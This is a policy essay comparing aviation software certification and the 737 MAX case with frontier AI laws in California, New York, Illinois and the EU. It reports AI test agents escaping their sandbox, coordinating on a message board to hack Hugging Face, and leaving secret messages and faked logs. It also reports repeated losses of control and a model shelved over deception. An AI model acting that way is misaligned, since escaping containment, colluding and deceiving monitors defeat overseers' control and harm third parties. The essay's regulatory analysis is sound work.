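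They concluded that regulators must either accept a much weaker limit for software or stop trying to measure whether software meets the strict one. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by the British reliability specialist Littlewood, likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

The third method resembles a common AI safeguard, in which one model monitors another. The same trick might work on two models trained on similar data, so the developer can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

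### Grading the process instead

Aviation regulators chose to judge software by the work done on it instead of measuring its failure rate. Manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, a document from the standards organisation RTCA that the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do and requires more work for the higher grades, but it sets no failure rate.

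| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition in each decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every outcome of each decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no set coverage |
| E | none | 0 | no set coverage |

At level A, someone other than the author must check much of the work. The developer must also trace the code back to written requirements, so that a reviewer can see why each part is there.

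These are process requirements, like most of SB 53's, but they are much easier to enforce strictly because an outside body specifies what the developer must do. For example, an auditor can check whether the tests exercised every statement in the code.

Nobody can show by experiment that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, or how much safer it is than level C. Still, Levy and Perl report that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under the standard. However, software that meets all its requirements can be dangerous if the requirements are wrong.

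DO-178C is also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody wrote its individual weights to meet a requirement. According to Levy and Perl, methods that prove exactly how a network will behave become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, has a working group on certifying neural networks for aircraft.

### Designs that the rules did not foresee

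When a new aircraft has an unusual feature that the regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions", which are rules for that design alone. If a design doesn't literally comply with an existing rule, the agency can still approve it if it finds that other features make it equally safe.

Both methods let officials try out a requirement before applying it to everyone. By 2022, the FAA had been applying most of its proposed new criteria for safety assessments to individual designs for about 15 years. Manufacturers had to meet requirements that were not yet in the general regulations, but they learned of them before certification, while they could still change the design.

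Special conditions can still miss a danger. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours, one battery caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston and another failed in flight over Japan nine days later. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of one such failure by then would have been about one in 200.

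Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the 787s in the United States until Boeing had enclosed the batteries in steel boxes that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance on checking the assumptions behind manufacturers' calculations for new technology. The FAA did not issue the final version of that guidance until 2024, after two crashes of another Boeing aircraft had revealed the same kind of weakness.

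### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was wrong, the software could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

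Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, and follow a procedure they already knew for uncontrolled movement of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. Because the failure was classified only as "major", the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply, and Boeing could rely on one sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators later concluded that a more severe classification should have ruled out using only one.

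Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but under easier conditions than those of the crashes. An NTSB official told reporters that the company had not tried the "actual scenario" of the crashes, according to Air101 (2019). In the tests, the stabiliser moved by itself, but in the real failures the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions without clear directions on how to consider several alerts at once.

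Boeing's safety work assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The company later let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far at low speeds, but kept the "major" classification.

A small error in such an assumption can put the result far over the limit. Say the sensor gives a false reading once every 100,000 hours. If every crew copes, false readings never cause a crash. If one crew in 100 doesn't, the chance of a crash is one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. The design would meet the limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to cope. To show that with 95% confidence, Boeing would have had to put 30,000 crews through a realistic simulation without any failures.

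### Who checked Boeing's work?

The FAA delegates much of its review to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. Delegation saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, and the company's specialists usually know the design best. But those specialists may hesitate to delay their employer's most important product.

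Some FAA officials who reviewed the aircraft also did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and Boeing persuaded the agency to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

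A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). MAX aircraft had made fewer than a million flights by then. A failure at the limit of one in a billion flight hours would happen about once in 400 million flights of two and a half hours.

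The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the problem. But it had already warned pilots about the problem, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, officials had the power to act and evidence of danger but waited, and this time people died in a second crash before the fix was ready.

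### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, doesn't activate if they disagree, and can't overpower the pilots.

Congress changed the certification law the next month. The FAA must now require manufacturers to consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes, and to hand over the data and assumptions behind their assessments. The agency must also individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It can't delegate its review of critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. In 2019 the FAA also took over Boeing's final inspection of each new MAX before delivery, and it began returning part of that work in September 2025.

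These reforms make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a bad assumption, but they don't replace assumptions with measurements. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If reviewers are satisfied that pilots will notice a failure and can handle it without too much work, the safety analysis can treat a correct response as certain.

Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers that can't verify an important assumption can either add a margin of safety to the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were wrong. A second sensor would have given the MAX such a margin, because a crash would no longer have depended on one false reading and the crew's response to it. An AI regulator could ask developers to do the same for their safeguards. A developer that says its monitors will catch 99% of attempts to misuse a model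 should have to show what happens if they catch only half.

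## What can regulators enforce today under the frontier AI laws in force?

Under California's SB 53, the state can punish a developer for not following a document that the developer itself wrote. Aviation officials, by contrast, check a manufacturer's software work against a document that an outside standards body wrote.

Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was in force as of December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act also applies to the largest developers, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

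### California's SB 53

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives large frontier developers five main duties that they can breach before a catastrophe:

1. publish a safety framework and follow it;
2. publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside testers;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the models inside the company, normally every three months;
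4. report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
5. make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

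The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before a release and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state requires any specific test. The Legislature acknowledges in its findings that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but none of the duties that follow requires it.

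A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and announce the change four weeks later, though the report it published with the model would still have to be truthful.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but it is less of a problem for official documents, because the law requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

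### How would California find out?

SB 53 does not provide for on-site inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but they don't have to send them to the state. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

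The whistleblower rules are therefore important. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and a judge can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report violations.

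Connecticut has adopted similar protections, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

SB 53 lets judges issue injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't mention injunctions against releasing a model. The Attorney General might still get an injunction against a release under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. But this would only work against a developer that had broken the law. Releasing a dangerous model does not violate SB 53 if the developer's framework allows the release and the developer reports the danger honestly.

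### New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

That ban was later repealed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed replacing the bill's text with California's wording, and that legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions in return. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York State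 Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the original article.

| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | prohibited | not prohibited |
| Safeguards | whatever is "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Evidence from tests | records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | published summaries of assessments and results |
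| Theft of model weights that hurts nobody | reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | not reportable |
| Injunctions | yes | not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Gluck's chart, from January 2026, still lists injunctions among the remedies, but the amendment's section on violations provides only for civil penalties.

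Hochul's complaint about specificity resembles the objections to SB 1047, and she removed the duty instead of defining it. She could have kept the ban and told an agency to write guidance on what "unreasonable" means, as nuclear and drug regulators did with their own vague duties. The amended law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that could have written this guidance.

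The New York office can write regulations to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Attorney General has no similar power. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The New York office could probably demand much more information from developers. Whether it could set a minimum level of safety is less clear, because the law doesn't require one.

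New York also requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail" and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and people to contact, so the requirement is closer to registration than licensing. A company that doesn't file one owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

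### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to follow a safety framework doesn't begin until January 2028. The penalties are the same as New York's, and the Attorney General enforces them.

From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, a first for a state AI law. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send it to the state.

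A version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial stake in each other or tying payment to the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

The audits should make broken promises much easier to discover. California's Attorney General could also use the published versions to decide whether to investigate under SB 53. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could get an excellent report.

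### Europe requires developers to reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model's advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Developers must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate models below that threshold as subject to the duties.

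The duties are broadly worded, and a separate, voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The Code requires developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. A developer must define risk levels based mainly on what a model can do, explain how it will decide whether each level is acceptable, and leave a margin of safety. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. According to CSIS, the Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts.

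Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but European officials can challenge them. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent if staff review suspicious conversations once a week. Doing those reviews would satisfy California law, but European officials could argue that weekly reviews don't adequately reduce the risk. They would have to show this without an agreed test of how much risk remains.

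Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to act on such an argument. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

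Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Those duties are separate from the ones for frontier models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
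|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Must reduce risk beyond its own promises | no | no | no | yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
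| Outside check | optional | optional | yearly audit of compliance | evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

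Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the framework, meaning it might be able to facilitate significant cyber harm.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without the safeguards.

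OpenAI replied that it didn't need the safeguards. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the framework required them only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its internal experts had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was still developing better tests.

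The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. It also said the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

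What the state would have to prove depends on who is right about the wording.

| Reading of the framework | What California would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The Midas Project's: high cyber risk is enough | the model had a High rating, and OpenAI released it without the safeguards |
| OpenAI's: high cyber risk and long-range autonomy | both of those things, and that the model had long-range autonomy |

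Under the Midas Project's reading, the duty is specific enough to breach. OpenAI itself assigned the model's rating, and officials could determine from company records whether it had installed the safeguards. A judge could therefore decide the case without measuring how dangerous the model was.

On OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would find the case much harder to win. The Attorney General would normally have to show that a violation was more likely than not, so the lack of a definitive test would help OpenAI. A drug company in the same position would lose because it has the burden of proof.

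SB 53 doesn't specify how a court should interpret an ambiguous framework. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often prefer the reading less favourable to whoever wrote it. A court could do the same here, since OpenAI alone chose the wording. But a framework isn't a contract, and OpenAI could reply that a penalty requires clear notice.

The law's good-faith exception would only partly protect OpenAI. It covers a company that said it was complying because it honestly misunderstood its framework. It doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, though a judge could consider an honest mistake less serious and set a lower penalty.

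The state would also need evidence that SB 53 covers the model. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that put only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, and the developer knows the real figure. OpenAI didn't publicly argue that the law doesn't cover its model. It told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

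The California Attorney General's lawyers could judge the wording, since they routinely interpret documents. SB 53 doesn't give them a technical agency to assess the model's autonomy, so they would have to hire experts and persuade a judge to believe those experts over OpenAI's.

The remedy is the weakest part, because the model was already on sale when the Midas Project complained and SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court counted the release as a single failure to follow the framework. Fortune's report that OpenAI could owe millions of dollars assumes several violations.

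The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that suit was over an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The dispute shows that SB 53 can be enforced before harm occurs when a company makes a clear promise, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid clear promises. If OpenAI's framework had plainly mentioned long-range autonomy from the start, the Midas Project's complaint would have been much weaker, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

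### Should developers write their own standards?

The best argument for self-written standards is that they give officials something to enforce while the science is unsettled. A developer also can't easily claim it lacked fair warning of a requirement it wrote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

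Companies sometimes apply their own standards even when that means giving up a planned release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

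This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, because OpenAI made the decision itself, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. The company could also have interpreted its standards more loosely, as its critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The main argument against letting developers write their own standards is that those who make more demanding commitments are more likely to be penalized. Suppose one developer promises 60 days of outside testing and completes 50, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes 10. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first did five times as much testing. A lawyer trying to protect a developer would therefore advise it to leave specific numbers out of its commitments.

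Public pressure pushes the other way, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the frameworks and compare them. But pressure alone hasn't produced consistently good results. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites the Midas Project, which graded companies on how well they kept the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers a C or worse.

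A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to state certain details precisely, such as which test result would stop a release and who would make that decision. Developers could still choose a weak threshold, but they couldn't hide it behind vague wording, and regulators could check test results against it. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" is a small step in this direction.

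Another option is a legal minimum that applies whatever a developer promises in its framework. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California for something like this in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had just paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could add better security controls. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

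A developer that bears those costs alone has an interest in making its competitors bear them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology, though Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. The concern about small companies would matter less if the new duties applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's framework duty does.

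## What happens when an AI system does harm that falls short of a catastrophe?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack when they attacked another company. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had put the models in a test network that should have had no route to the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

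The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find information that would help them on the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board they were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

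The harm was small. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, though in late July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". According to a ChatGPT-written summary of California's later lawsuit, included in Hetzscholdt's *California sued OpenAI* (2026), Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks on repairs. If that meant 50 people at $10,000 a week each, the repairs cost $1 million, a thousandth of the damage that makes an event a catastrophe under the state laws.

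### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

SB 53's duties to follow a safety framework and be truthful about it apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Harm short of a catastrophe can also trigger the duty to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. For example, a developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it if even one person is injured. If the model breaks into a company's servers but injures no one, the developer doesn't have to report it unless the model meets the law's definition of dangerously deceptive.

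That definition has three parts:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour;
- its behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Within weeks of the attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote that all three were uncertain. Later evidence makes the deception easier to show. Mission Local reports that the research group METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

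KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed network, not deception of OpenAI.

The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove. Agents that can break into a technology company might also be able to break into a hospital, but Arnold and Llerena considered the attack far from an event that kills dozens of people. They also object that officials often can't tell whether an incident shows a higher risk until they know the details the report is supposed to provide.

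At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether any developer has reported another incident. Developers file their reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Cal OES gives the governor and legislature only an anonymised yearly summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

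Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. It might have, since the bill covered some control failures that hurt nobody. But those failures had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed under either law that the attack did so.

In September, the Midas Project made a different complaint under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI's framework contains that promise, the breach should be easy to prove. But the remedy would be a fine of up to $1 million, which wouldn't make the test network more secure.

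### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites one law on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, which limits the state to fines and does not require developers to test their models safely. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

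California's unfair competition law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state can win without showing that anyone lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept going despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A court could decide much of this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its records, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

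A breach of SB 53 could also count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law. Private groups can sue under that law too, but they must show that they lost money or property. This requirement could be an obstacle for the four organisations asking a court to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

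The state can collect up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, and courts can count each deceptive message as a separate violation. The penalty for 80 violations would be at most $200,000, but totals can be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under this law and a related false advertising law.

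A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of a road. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, but it doesn't have to kill anyone. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them. OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations and that the danger to everyone else is speculative.

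The number of incidents therefore matters. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A developer can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone, so the other incidents may have been less serious than his wording suggests. But the complaint describes other attacks, including one on foreign government databases that held health information and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

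OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but that is a weak defence because a whole industry can be careless, as in the tugboat case.

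### How a court order could prevent the next attack

In a nuisance case, a judge can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. Unlike damages, which compensate people for past harm, an abatement order protects people who haven't yet been hurt.

California courts have used this power against lead paint. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to find and remove lead paint in older homes. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use decades earlier, despite knowing that lead was poisonous. The local governments didn't have to show that the paint in any particular home had poisoned a child.

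A judge could similarly order OpenAI to run hacking tests only on computers not connected to the internet, to stop a test whenever monitoring fails, and to let outside engineers inspect the system. The engineers could check whether OpenAI complied without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

It would be harder to write an order that let OpenAI resume testing once it was safe. Fifteen other states have asked for something like this, demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that it can test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does, but the states' letter isn't a court order, and somebody would still have to decide what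 evidence was enough.

Lawsuits are also slow. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled it for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but the state would have to show that it was reasonably likely to win.

Bonta might struggle to do that without more evidence. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The outside researchers OpenAI let in have published more, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

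### The argument for regulating precursors

A precursor is a smaller failure with some of the same causes as a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers study failed pumps and power cuts because meltdowns are too rare to provide enough data. An AI regulator could likewise track how often agents leave their test environments, how often monitoring misses these escapes and how long the developer takes to notice.

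Precursors have the advantage of being frequent enough to count. Suppose a developer loses control of its agents 80 times one year and 40 times the next. If the incidents are independent and the company looks for them equally hard in both years, a difference that large would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The regulator could conclude that something had improved. If it counted only catastrophes, it would probably record zero in both years and learn almost nothing.

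Regulators could also act on precursors without proving that a catastrophe was likely. If an agent escapes because of a flaw in its test network, an official can order the developer to fix the flaw and check the repair. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report losses of control and model thefts even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of incidents that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards, and more information about models that companies use internally but haven't released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included at least one model that the public couldn't use.

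### Do small failures predict large ones?

A falling number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of catastrophe is falling. It also depends on how likely each incident is to become a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Losses of control per year | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before new safeguards | 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
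| After, with models of similar ability | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| After, with much stronger models | 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.8% |

The regulator would see incidents fall by three-quarters in both of the later cases, but with stronger models the danger would be unchanged. Incidents can also share a cause. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator could count it as one failure or as 700.

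A company can track the wrong failures, as BP did before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Injuries such as slips and falls have little to do with explosions. Federal investigators found a better warning in at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same equipment.

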